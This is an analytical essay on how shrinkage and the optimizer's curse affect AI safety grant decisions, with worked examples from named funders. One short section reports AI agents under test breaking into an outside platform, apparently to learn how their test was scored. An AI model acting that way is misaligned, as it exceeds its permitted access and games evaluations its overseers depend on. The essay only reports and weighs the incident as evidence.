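|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | $6 |
| 12 (posterior mean, error spread of one order) | 1.7 | $75 |
| 1,700 (posterior mean, error spread of two orders) | 0.012 | $10,600 |
| 60,000 (median overstatement, error spread of two orders) | 0.0003 | $375,000 |

For comparison, GiveWell's later estimate for its vaccination incentives grant in Nigeria works out to about $2,150 per death prevented. If only people alive today count, the AI grant remains the better choice unless its estimate is more than about 340 times too high. It stays far ahead if the error spread is one order of magnitude. If the spread is two orders, it falls behind, and its cost per death prevented is about what Kaas gave for asteroid tracking. Errors in the other four factors could reduce its value further. A funder that also values future generations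 could still prefer the AI grant after a much larger correction.

Future generations complicate the relation between risk and value, though. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it. A simple model shows why. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value v, and that each century carries the same risk r. Surviving this century is then worth v/r, counting the centuries that may follow. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r, so it is worth

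f × r × v/r = f × v.

In this model, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk is 1% or 20% per century, because at the higher risk humanity would probably not last long anyway. Overstating all threats by the same factor therefore does not inflate the value of removing a given share of the total risk, though overstating AI's share of that total still inflates the value of grants to reduce AI risk. But if the danger is temporary, so that surviving this century leads to a long and safe future, the value of a grant is again nearly proportional to the size of the risk.

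### What AI incidents can add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. Gowers began his essay before he knew the incident's more disturbing details, and he later discarded his draft and started again.

Such incidents happened after AI had already reached the top of many people's lists, so unlike older arguments, they could not have put it there by chance. This makes them a partly fresh test of the concern, although people who already fear AI may look harder for alarming incidents and report them more often.

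The break-in is direct evidence that AI agents can exceed their instructions and get into outside systems. It is much weaker evidence about whether future systems could kill everyone, or whether people would stop them first. The number of deaths AI has caused so far is no better as evidence. titotal illustrates the problem with data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a power law. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, since the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. A slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower. AI has caused too few deaths to fit such a curve, and any trend would describe current systems, not the future ones people worry about.

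How much an incident should change a funder's mind depends on how much more likely it is if the extinction risk is high than if it is low. Suppose a funder gives odds of 10,000 to 1 against the high-risk view, and a break-in like this one is four times as likely if that view is right. The odds against it fall to 2,500 to 1. The funder would need seven independent incidents of this strength in total to consider the high-risk view more likely than not. Several break-ins with a common cause, such as the same flaw in how a company isolates its tests, would count for little more than one.

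## How much would shrinkage change which AI safety projects are funded?

Shrinkage matters to a funder choosing among AI safety projects only if it changes which projects get money, or how much. When estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage keeps them in the same order, so a funder with money for 20 grants of a fixed size would choose the same 20 projects with or without shrinkage.

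### Budgets and bars

Shrinkage would lead a funder with a fixed bar to make fewer grants. Suppose the prior and the estimation error both have a standard deviation of 1, the prior mean is 0 and the bar is 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and 24% of them exceed the bar. Shrinkage gives each estimate a weight of 0.5, so a project needs an estimate above 2 to have a posterior mean above 1. Only 8% of projects have one, so the funder would make about two thirds fewer grants.

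The grants that shrinkage removes are worth 0.72 on average, which is below the funding bar of 1, so the funder is right to drop them. But about 35% of them are truly worth more than 1, and the funder can't tell which. In the whole pool, 16% of projects are truly above the bar. The funder supports too many projects if it uses the raw estimates, and only half as many as deserve funding if it uses the corrected ones. Shrinkage can't identify the remaining deserving projects, because it adds no information about individual projects.

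The bar should stay at 1 only if it reflects something outside the list of projects, such as how much good the money would do in another cause or in a later year. Many funders instead find their bar by working down a ranked list until the money runs out, which makes the bar an unshrunk estimate. In this example, if such a funder had money for 24% of the projects, its weakest grant would have an estimate of 1 and a posterior mean of 0.5. It should lower the bar to 0.5 and fund the same projects. If it shrank the estimates but kept the old bar, it would leave most of its budget unspent.

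Some AI safety funders have a fixed bar, and others have one that moves with their budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had a threshold of between 2.0 and 2.5 on its scoring scale for years and had raised it to 2.9 by 2023. *The Grant Decision Boundary* lists lightly fictionalised grants that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected, and tells donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. The fund's bar therefore moves with its budget, so uniform shrinkage would change little about which projects it funds.

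Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a rule closer to a fixed bar, under which the funder should support any opportunity that is cost-effective enough. But in the funder's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work writes that staff time is the main limit and that the funder will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. A shortage of staff time works like a fixed budget.

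### A training programme and a research agenda

Shrinkage has more effect when some estimates are much noisier than others. Suppose a funder is choosing between a programme that trains AI safety researchers and a new research agenda. The funder measures value as a multiple of the typical application's value, so the prior median is 1, and thinks true values have a spread of half an order of magnitude.

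The training programme has run for several years, and the funder can count how many graduates took jobs in the field. Its estimate is 10, with an error spread of a quarter of an order. Nobody has tried the research agenda. Its estimate is 1,000, with an error spread of a full order. The lognormal formula gives these results:

| Project | Estimate | Prior spread (orders) | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
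|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training programme | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Research agenda, same prior spread | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Research agenda, wider prior spread | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 119 |

If both projects have the same prior spread, shrinkage removes the agenda's hundredfold lead and puts the training programme slightly ahead. If new research agendas instead have a prior spread of one order of magnitude, with the same estimates and error spreads, the agenda is more than 16 times as good as the programme. The two projects tie when the prior spread for agendas is 0.51 orders of magnitude, so a small increase in that spread would reverse the decision of a funder that started with 0.5.

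The prior median matters much less here than the prior spread. With a prior spread of one order of magnitude, the agenda would still rank above the application even if the typical research agenda were worth only 1/270 as much as the typical application. The agenda could rank higher even if nearly all new agendas were close to worthless, as long as a few were enormously valuable and the estimates were at least somewhat informative about which ones.

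The funder can't tell from its estimates alone how much to shrink them. If its estimates for new agendas have a spread of 1.41 orders of magnitude, the prior and error spreads could be one order each, which gives the posterior mean of 119. They could also be 0.5 and 1.32 orders respectively, which gives a posterior mean of 4.2 and makes the training programme clearly the better grant.

### How much of a funded list changes

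A single close contest doesn't show how much a whole list of grants would change. For that, take a large pool in which half the projects are grounded and half are speculative, with the same error spreads as the training programme and the research agenda. All have a prior median of 1, and the grounded ones have a prior spread of 0.5 orders. For every 100 applications, the funder makes either 20 grants or 5:

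| Prior spread of speculative projects | Grants made | Chosen by raw estimate | Chosen by posterior mean | Grants that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders | 20 | 6 grounded, 14 speculative | 10 grounded, 10 speculative | 4 |
| 0.5 orders | 5 | 0 grounded, 5 speculative | 4 grounded, 1 speculative | 4 |
| 1 order | 20 | 5 grounded, 15 speculative | 2 grounded, 18 speculative | 3 |
| 1 order | 5 | 0 grounded, 5 speculative | 0 grounded, 5 speculative | 0 |

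With the narrower prior, shrinkage replaces about a fifth of the grants on a list of 20 and about three quarters of those on a list of 5. Choosing by posterior mean raises the average true value of the 20 grants by only about 3%, because the grants that drop out are not much worse than the ones that replace them. It raises the average true value of the 5 grants by about half. A funder that supports only the very best-looking speculative projects therefore benefits most from shrinkage.

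With the wider prior, shrinkage can move money toward speculative projects. A speculative project with an estimate of 3.3 then has the same posterior mean as a grounded one with an estimate of 9.3, since its wide posterior includes a small chance of enormous value. People often assume that a correction for the optimizer's curse must favour safe grants, but this depends on the prior. (A funder that compared posterior medians would still prefer the grounded project here.)

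Shrinkage is most likely to change a decision when the funder can afford only one of two projects and the higher estimate is also the noisier one. Clear examples are choosing between a new research agenda and a proven training programme, or between a first grant to an unknown team and a renewal for an established one.

Calling the training programme "proven" may overstate the evidence for it, however. MATS, one of the best-known real programmes, reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving. A funder can check that figure, but not how much each extra researcher reduces the risk from AI. If the research agenda's estimate depends on the same doubtful guess, an error in that guess affects both projects equally and doesn't change their ranking. If it doesn't, an error spread of a quarter of an order of magnitude is far too small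 for the training programme. At three quarters of an order of magnitude, the programme's posterior mean falls to 3.2, and the research agenda ranks higher even with the narrower prior.

MATS was also once a speculative project. In 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant of $250,000, the programme was a side project of people affiliated with a Stanford student initiative. The first cohort had five fellows and was run without permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people.

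### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2011 for shrinking high estimates, made the case for "hits-based giving" at Open Philanthropy in 2016. The funder would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value was high enough. He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does, as they do for venture capital's profits.

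A small share of grants can do all the good even when a funder has no reason to trust its highest estimates. Karnofsky used the example of a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. If a funder makes 1,000 such grants, about 100 will succeed and do all the good. But every grant had the same true value, an expected 500 deaths prevented, so the prior spread of true values is zero. Any differences among the funder's estimates would be noise, and choosing grants by those estimates would be no better than choosing at random.

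Hits-based giving supports high estimates only if true values also vary widely, so that some projects are much better bets than others before their outcomes are known. Karnofsky made this stronger claim when he wrote that some high-risk projects are much more promising than others, and most of his advice is about how to find them. In the example above, this amounts to claiming that the prior spread of speculative projects is closer to 1 than to 0.5.

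Karnofsky's historical evidence is mainly about outcomes. It includes the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that survivorship bias was possible, since people remember the successes, but thought he had not drawn the examples from a huge number of candidates. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to get it done.

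Even a complete count of hits and failures would not give the prior spread, because the thousand identical grants would also produce plenty of both. A funder would also need to know whether the projects that looked best beforehand did more good than the others. Coefficient Giving's more recent account of the approach, *Hits-Based Giving*, offers some evidence of this kind. It says that past performance predicts future results, and calls the value of a strong track record one of the funder's most consistent findings. If so, some teams are better bets than others, and a funder can partly identify them in advance. But the account gives no figures, and a record of good execution is less informative when the main uncertainty is whether a project's idea is right.

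Hits-based giving also tends to widen the errors. Karnofsky argued that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a case it can fully explain in writing. He accepted that such a funder would sometimes back projects favoured by many of its staff's friends and few outsiders. These are sensible ways to reach neglected ideas, but they remove checks that would catch mistakes. Moving from proven to speculative projects therefore supports higher estimates only if the true values spread out at least as much as the errors do. Advocates of hits-based giving have so far concentrated on the true values.

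Coefficient Giving is now more cautious about the results it expects, saying that some grants will achieve nothing, many will do about as well as expected, and a few will account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants even when a riskier one looks better in theory. This is close to shrinkage, but the funder gives no formula, and it is correcting for suspected optimism rather than for the bias that comes from selecting the grants with the highest estimates.

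Manifund runs a platform on which selected individuals, called regrantors, give away donors' money. Its *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. One of its examples is Timaeus, a research group that four regrantors supported with $143,000 in August 2023.

The argument is valid if a single success is worth more than the entire programme cost and would not have happened without the grant. Most of the evidence that Timaeus succeeded is later funding. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists a $455,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund within months, two grants totalling $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and a 2026 merger into Resolution, which received $160 million. But a later grant reflects another funder's estimate, which may share the same errors, and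 the $160 million was for all of Resolution, a much larger new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's early grant also suggests that Timaeus might have survived without the first grant, unless the first grant helped it win the second.

### How AI safety funders score proposals

The major AI safety funders differ a good deal in how they put a value on a proposal and in how many people do so:

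| Funder | How it values proposals | Who judges them | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Judgement against a bar, with forecasts | Typically an investigator and one approver | A list of grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund (as of 2023) | Scores from −5 to +5 | A lead investigator, sometimes with others | Payout reports, but none recently |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Curves for the value of each extra dollar | Up to 12 people | Amounts recommended by each group |
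| Manifund | Regrantors' own judgement | Sometimes one person | All proposals and grants |

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of AI safety. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it gave $400 million to AI safety in 226 grants in 2025, compared with $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $6 million through Manifund. Coefficient Giving says its methods for evaluating cost-effectiveness are most developed in global health, although similar principles guide its other work. The forecasts its staff log for their grants can reveal errors in estimates of the chance of success, but not in estimates of how much a success is worth.

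Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, and the funder has removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. It approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. Speed matters if powerful AI may arrive within a few years. The funder can probably rely on an estimate far above the bar when the grantee is well known, but less so when the project is new, because a very high estimate is then more likely to contain a large error.

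In the process the Long-Term Future Fund described in 2023, a lead investigator scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold. The same threshold applies to a single score and to an average of several, although the average is less noisy. Suppose that applications' true scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each manager's error also has a standard deviation of 1. A single score of 3.4 then shrinks to 2.2, while four independent scores averaging 3.0 shrink to 2.6, so the application with the lower average has the higher expected true score.

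The scale's maximum of +5 is also a crude safeguard, because it limits how far one manager's belief that a project is a thousand times better than the rest can raise its average. The same cap hides real differences among the highest-scoring projects. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that four of the fund's six managers gave the maximum score to a $35,000 grant for John Wentworth's research on AI alignment. A fifth gave a lower score and the sixth did not score it. Readers can't tell whether the four thought the grant was just good enough for the top score or far better than that. The fund may have changed its method since 2023. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes it as in a transitional period, with no payout report for a long time.

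### Twelve recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the most about disagreement. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which 12 recommenders advised the investor Jaan Tallinn, six on a main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. Each recommender drew a curve for each project showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. Tallinn drew similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender, and software turned all the curves into grants. A simulated thirteenth recommender used the average of everyone's curves.

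The recommendations came to $34.33 million. Of the 88 projects in the published table, 33 got money from the recommenders of only one track, leaving aside the simulated average, and nine got money from all three. Some of the amounts were very different:

| Project | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
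| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| MATS | $289,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

These gaps overstate how much the recommenders disagreed about value. The tracks had different purposes and budgets, and a recommender has less reason to support a project that others have already funded. Mowshowitz (2025), one of the freedom track's recommenders, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave low priority to all talent development, partly because he expected others to support it. The $0 for MATS from his track is therefore poor evidence that anyone there thought it worthless. He also says he had no time to investigate every exciting application seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

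The process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one recommender over projects that everyone mildly likes. The simulated average controlled only about a tenth of the money. Favouring enthusiasm protects unusual ideas, but it also exposes the fund to a winner's curse among its recommenders. Suppose that one of six recommenders values a project at 100 times the typical application and the other five value it at 1. If each estimate has an independent error spread of one order of magnitude and the prior spread is half an order of magnitude, the enthusiast's estimate alone gives a posterior mean of 4.3, while all six together give 2.1. The enthusiast deserves more weight than the other five if they know something the others don't, as a recommender with experience of the field might.

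For this funder, shrinkage would probably change the size of grants more than the list of recipients. Roughly three quarters of the 120 or so proposals in the 2025 round received a recommendation, in amounts from about $16,000 to just over $2 million. Most of the selection happens earlier, when other advisers decide which applicants get a small fast grant and with it a guaranteed place in the round. Suppose a recommender believes that the value of an extra dollar to a project halves when the project's funding doubles. The best split then gives each project money in proportion to its estimated value, so a project with ten times the estimate of another gets ten times the money. After shrinkage with a weight of 0.5 on a log scale, it should get only about three times as much.

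The curves also contain errors. *SFF is very suboptimal*, by a main-track recommender in the 2026 round, describes a colleague whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after the author objected. A commenter who thought they were the colleague described said the figures made more sense in context. The author read no application in full and suspects that several recommenders left some settings at their defaults.

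The fund replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50 each, and divided the work among themselves. If all 12 recommenders did the minimum, the average project got three opinions. The author still guesses that the grants achieve more than half of what a better process could achieve with the same budget.

### No published comparison

Manifund's regrantors may never write down an estimate of a grant's value, in which case there is nothing to shrink. In a talk, the head of Manifund (2025) complained that funders budget grants "to cost, not value", meaning that they set the size of a grant by what the applicant needs to spend. A regrantor who agrees to pay a researcher's salary has judged that the work is worth at least that much, but has not said how much more.

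Some donors have started to write such numbers down. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) considers what each of 18 public AI safety proposals would achieve with no donation, part of the money or all of it. The outcomes are specific enough to check, such as whether a sitting member of parliament signs a campaign's public statement, so they are useful for measuring errors in forecasts. But they don't show how much a proposal would reduce risk, and the method excludes proposals, such as community spaces, whose benefits don't fit a chosen outcome.

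None of these funders appears to have published a formal shrinkage calculation for AI safety grants, or a list of the grants it would make before and after one, so the calculations above show only how large the change could be. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is probably best placed to make the comparison. For *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund reran the round with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million to see where the money would go. It could similarly rerun the round with shrunken curves, but someone would first have to decide how widely the true values of speculative projects vary.

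## What can a funder do besides shrinking estimates?

Shrinkage requires a prior spread and an error spread, and a funder of speculative projects can measure neither well. The funder can instead correct the estimates in another way, or accept that they are unreliable and try to limit the damage.

### Ranking by a low percentile

Noah Haber (2022), in *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, which shared first prize in GiveWell's contest for criticism of its own work, argued that ranking programmes by best guesses favours the uncertain ones. Haber recommended a method that doesn't need a prior. The evaluator gives the key inputs a range of possible values, runs the model many times with inputs drawn from those ranges, and ranks programmes by a low percentile of the results, such as the 20th, which 80% of the results exceed.

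In a normal distribution, the 20th percentile is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the rule subtracts 0.84 error spreads from each raw estimate. We can try this on the earlier simulation of 15 grounded and 15 speculative interventions:

| | Top grounded intervention | Top speculative intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw estimate (lives) | 194 | 388 |
| 20th percentile | 152 | 220 |
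| Average true value | 155 | 78 |

The rule corrects the grounded estimate almost perfectly, but it still ranks the speculative intervention first. To bring the speculative estimate down to 78, the funder would have to use the 6th percentile. No single percentile suits both kinds of intervention, because the right correction depends on the spread of the prior, which the rule leaves out.

GiveWell already adjusts its estimates for uncertain programmes such as deworming. It rejected the rule because using a low percentile would correct those estimates a second time. Even if it removed its adjustments and corrected only the final figure, it would prefer to shrink that figure toward a prior for the programme, because a fixed percentile might not match what its staff believe.

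A percentile rule penalises spread even when the posterior mean is exactly right. With the narrower prior for both, the training programme and research agenda discussed earlier had nearly equal posterior means of 7.2 and 6.8, but their 20th percentiles are 4.1 and 1.7. To rank equally under the rule, the agenda would need a posterior mean about 2.3 times as high as the programme's. A funder that values reliable results for their own sake might accept that penalty, but one that maximises expected value shouldn't.

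The rule is even harsher if the simulated results include the chance that a project fails. Any grant with more than a 20% chance of achieving nothing then has a 20th percentile of zero, so the rule can't distinguish between hits-based grants. Replying to a comment about heavy-tailed distributions, Haber said that the suggested rules ignore how heavy the right tail is and are very sensitive to the left. These rules protect a funder against inflated hopes, but most of a speculative grant's value may be in the right tail.

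The result also depends on how much of the uncertainty the funder models. Tanae Rao, who co-wrote another contest entry, gives an example in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. Charity A relies on precise trials from a different setting, and Charity B relies on less precise trials from its own setting. If the evaluator models only the statistical error in the trials, B looks more uncertain, although A's results may be the less reliable guide. Explicit shrinkage has the same weakness. In Rao's rough calculation, the charity behind the Nigerian vaccination incentives ranked second among GiveWell's top charities when the estimates had an eighth of their full error spread, third at a quarter, and fourth at half or more. (Rao no longer endorses every argument in the piece.)

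GiveWell still ranks programmes by its best guesses, but has decided to publish ranges for important inputs. In its example of a malaria net campaign in Uganda, the best guess is 18×, and the 25th and 75th percentiles are 7× and 27×. Staff can use such ranges to see where to look for errors, but not to find a benefit or harm that the model omits.

### A second estimate of the finalists

A funder can remove the effect of selection without knowing the prior by estimating the winning grant again. The errors in the first estimates determine which grant wins, but the errors in the second estimate still average zero if they are independent of the first ones. In the earlier example of two grants worth 10 microdooms each, the winner's first estimate averages 12.5 and its second averages 10.

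*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this and compares it with sample splitting in machine learning, where developers choose a model using one part of their data and measure its accuracy on the rest. Unlike those developers, a funder that commissions new estimates can use all its evidence in the first round, but it has to pay for more staff time. It can limit the cost by re-estimating only the finalists, although this excludes good proposals whose first estimates were low by chance.

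The second analyst should not reuse inputs from the first estimate. Suppose an estimate is the product of five factors with equally large, independent errors, and the winning estimate is ten times too high. If the analyst estimates all five from scratch, the new figure should be about right on a log scale. If the analyst copies three of them, three fifths of the error remains on that scale, and the second estimate is typically still four times too high. Errors also carry over, less visibly, if the analyst sees the first figure and stays close to it, or interviews the same persuasive applicant.

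When proposals compete against each other, copying a number they all share, such as the chance of catastrophe, does less harm because an error in it doesn't help any of them win. If the funder judges each proposal against a fixed bar instead, that number needs a fresh estimate too.

The curse returns if the funder uses the second estimates to choose among the finalists. With five equally good finalists, the highest second estimate will be too high by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of the error. Machine learning developers make this mistake when they test several models on the data they set aside and report the best score.

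A funder with a prior can avoid the problem by combining both estimates. The invented grant to build a test for AI models had a first estimate of 4 microdooms, which shrank to 1.6 when the prior mean and prior spread were both 1 and the error spread was 2. Suppose a second, equally noisy estimate comes to 2. Their average is 3, which gets a weight of one third, so the posterior mean is 1.67. The second estimate is half the first, but it slightly raises the funder's opinion of the grant because it is above the 1.6 the funder already expected.

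More scrutiny helps less when no evidence can settle the question. titotal points out that enough good trials will show whether a drug works, but no experiment directly tests the probability of extinction. Even for asteroids, astronomers can estimate how often a large one will be on course for Earth, but not how likely people are to deflect it. For the invented grant, a second analyst could probably improve the estimate of whether the team will build a working test, but might only add another guess about the chance of catastrophe.

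### Paying for a pilot

A small grant can produce evidence that desk research cannot. Whether the grant is worth the money depends on how likely the result is to change the funder's decision.

Suppose a funder expects a grant to do 20% less good than its marginal alternative, so it would reject the grant at full size. We can set the value of the marginal alternative, the bar, at 0 and let one unit be the good that the grant's full budget would do if spent at the bar. The grant then has a posterior mean of −0.2. Its posterior standard deviation is 1, so the grant could easily be much better or worse than this.

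Now suppose a pilot would measure the grant's true value with an error whose standard deviation is 1. The pilot's result would then get a weight of 0.5. The funder can't know in advance whether the result will raise or lower the posterior mean, but it can calculate the standard deviation of the possible updated means. This is the current posterior standard deviation times the square root of the weight, or 1 × √0.5 ≈ 0.7.

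After the pilot, the funder will pay for the full grant only if the updated mean is above 0. The option to continue is therefore worth the average of the updated mean, counting all negative values as zero. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, this is

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s),

where Φ(m/s) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below m/s, and φ(m/s) is the height of the normal curve at that point. With m = −0.2 and s = 0.7, the option is worth

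−0.2 × 0.39 + 0.7 × 0.38 ≈ 0.19.

The funder has a 39% chance of continuing, and if it does, the grant is worth 0.49 above the bar on average. A pilot that does no good in itself is therefore worth paying for if it costs less than 19% of the full budget. For a $200,000 grant, the limit is about $38,000, and a $20,000 pilot would leave a net gain of 0.09 units.

The option loses most of its value if the pilot is a poor test:

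| Error spread of the pilot | Spread of updated means | Chance of continuing | Value before the pilot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a perfect test) | 1.0 | 42% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 39% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 26% | 0.05 |

Many pilots in AI safety may be closer to the last row. In a few months, a funder could learn whether a team can build a prototype, but would learn little about whether the finished tool would prevent a catastrophe. If most of the funder's uncertainty is about the second question, even a very successful prototype should not move the posterior mean far.

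The calculation also assumes the funder is willing to stop funding. If it renews every pilot that didn't fail badly, it will fund most of the grants it meant to reject. It must also shrink the pilot's result. In this example, the result has to be above 0.2, not just above 0, to bring the updated mean over the bar. A funder that runs many pilots and accepts the best results without shrinking them brings back the optimizer's curse at the second stage.

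A speculative grant can be a better candidate for a pilot than a grounded one with the same posterior mean. In the earlier simulation, both kinds of intervention had a prior spread of 100 lives, but after the first estimate the posterior standard deviation was 89 lives for the speculative ones and 45 for the grounded ones. A funder would therefore learn more from piloting a speculative intervention than from an equally precise pilot of a grounded one. The commenter Jack_S, discussing titotal's ranking of threats, argues similarly that good research on an uncertain but promising idea can change what many other people support. A pilot is therefore more valuable if the funder publishes the result.

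Naguib (2023), in *The Funder's Meta-Problem*, simulated a funder that repeatedly chooses interventions and can re-evaluate them. The funder achieved substantially more when it planned when to re-evaluate than when it relied on a single study. This result supports re-evaluating an intervention before renewing its grant, though real funders must also consider what is lost by delay.

### Spreading the money

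David T, a commenter on titotal's ranking, argued that the need to diversify follows trivially from the curse, because a funder that puts everything into the top-ranked threat has probably chosen the one with the largest error and neglected the real worst threat. Another commenter, simon, replied that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best bet.

simon is right if the estimates are equally noisy, the options share a prior and each extra dollar does as much good as the last. In the earlier simulation of 30 interventions with equal error spreads, the one with the highest estimate saves an average of 183 lives per million dollars. If the funder splits the million equally among the top ten, it saves about 95. The top estimate is badly inflated, but the intervention behind it is still better on average than the ones ranked below it. When the estimates are not equally noisy,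 shrinkage may change which option is the best bet, but it doesn't give the funder a reason to choose several.

Diminishing returns give a funder a reason to split its money between fields. Suppose the first dollar does 3 units of good in one field and 2 in another, and the good done per dollar falls by 1 unit for every million dollars the funder adds to a field. With $3 million to spend, the funder should put $2 million into the first field and $1 million into the second. This achieves 5.5 million units, compared with 4.5 million if all the money goes to the first field. The same argument would apply if both estimates were perfectly accurate, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer's curse.

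Risk aversion is another reason to diversify. If a funder makes ten grants of equal size with independent results, the share of its money that goes to successful grants varies less from year to year than if it makes one. This may matter to an organisation whose donors would leave after a complete failure, but it matters less to a small donor who provides little of a field's funding.

simon also suggests that applicants may feed biased information to a funder that predictably picks the highest estimate, even without meaning to. Suppose that two projects have honest estimates of 10 and 9. If the winner takes the whole budget, the second project gains everything by raising its estimate to 10.1. If the funder divides the money in proportion to the estimates, the same exaggeration raises the project's share only from 47% to 50%. A lottery among near-ties, such as the one the Swiss fund considered,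 also weakens the incentive to exaggerate slightly. The price is that honest but weaker projects get more money than their estimates justify.

A funder can also practice worldview diversification, which means dividing its budget among broad sets of moral and factual assumptions and looking for the best grants under each. Open Philanthropy, for example, kept separate budgets for work that mainly helps people alive today and work meant to protect the long-term future. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher there, explained the reasoning in a 2021 interview that a commenter quotes under titotal's post. She described the split as a way for the institution to avoid staking everything on one very specific idea of how to do good, and did not claim that a rigorous philosophical argument supports it.

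Splitting the money into separate budgets limits how much a cause can receive because of an inflated estimate. An enormous figure for extinction risk, for example, can't shift money out of the global health budget. But the curse still affects choices within each budget, and someone has to decide how large the budgets should be. If returns are constant and neither option does harm, an even split between two options achieves at least half as much as putting everything into the better one. This is useful insurance for a funder that can't tell whether existential-risk grants are a hundred times better than health grants or a hundred times worse. It does not raise expected value, and if one side is a hundred times better, the funder gives up almost half of the good it could have done.

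### Letting several models vote

All these methods depend on a model of each grant, which may omit something important. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by Holden Karnofsky, proposes a looser approach called cluster thinking. The funder looks at a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the influence of each according to how reliable it seems. In sequence thinking, the funder puts every consideration into one calculation and accepts the result.

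Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the vaccine charity's estimate twice and cuts the space charity's estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%. Together, these discounts divide the first estimate by 4 and the second by 8,000. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times as high, and a guess about the value of a galactic civilisation can easily make it so. A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as one weak point in the space charity's favour, and would give it no more weight if it showed a 100,000-fold advantage than if it showed a tenfold one.

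This protects against errors that shrinkage can miss, such as a missing step in the model. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check the weights. In the comments, Helen Toner observed that answering each refuted argument with a new one can look very much like rationalisation, and Karnofsky agreed that the two are often hard to tell apart. Robert Wiblin objected that cluster thinking may fail less often, but in the cases with the highest stakes. If astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, a cluster thinker's view of the space charity might not change at all.

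Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tried to formalise the approach. If model i gives an expected value of eᵢ with an uncertainty of uᵢ, and the models' errors are normal and independent, then

combined estimate = (e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …).

When there are two models, and one is the prior and the other is the funder's estimate, formal cluster thinking is the same as the α formula. It is therefore a kind of shrinkage with more sources of information, and the funder still has to decide how uncertain each source is.

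Nick Beckstead questioned the formula with an example. An action is worth 1,000, give or take 10, under one model and 10,000, give or take 100, under another. The formula gives 1,089, although a value near that is almost impossible under the second model. Beckstead's first instinct was to give each model a probability of being right and take the weighted average, which would be 5,500 if the two were equally likely.

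But an extreme model can still dominate such an average. Suppose a funder is 99% sure of a model in which a grant is worth 10, and gives a 1% chance to one in which it is worth 10 billion. The average is about 100 million. Reducing the 1% to 0.01% still leaves an average of about a million, almost all of it from the extreme model, which is the problem that cluster thinking was meant to solve.

Karnofsky's method can avoid this because it combines whole distributions, and a value stays likely only if none of the models makes it very unlikely. In his worked example, three models had means of about 156 billion, 2,463 and 2,495. The combined distribution had a mean of 5,289, whereas a simple average of the three means would be 52 billion. (Karnofsky originally reported the combined median, 961, as if it were the expected value, and added a note after Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out the difference.)

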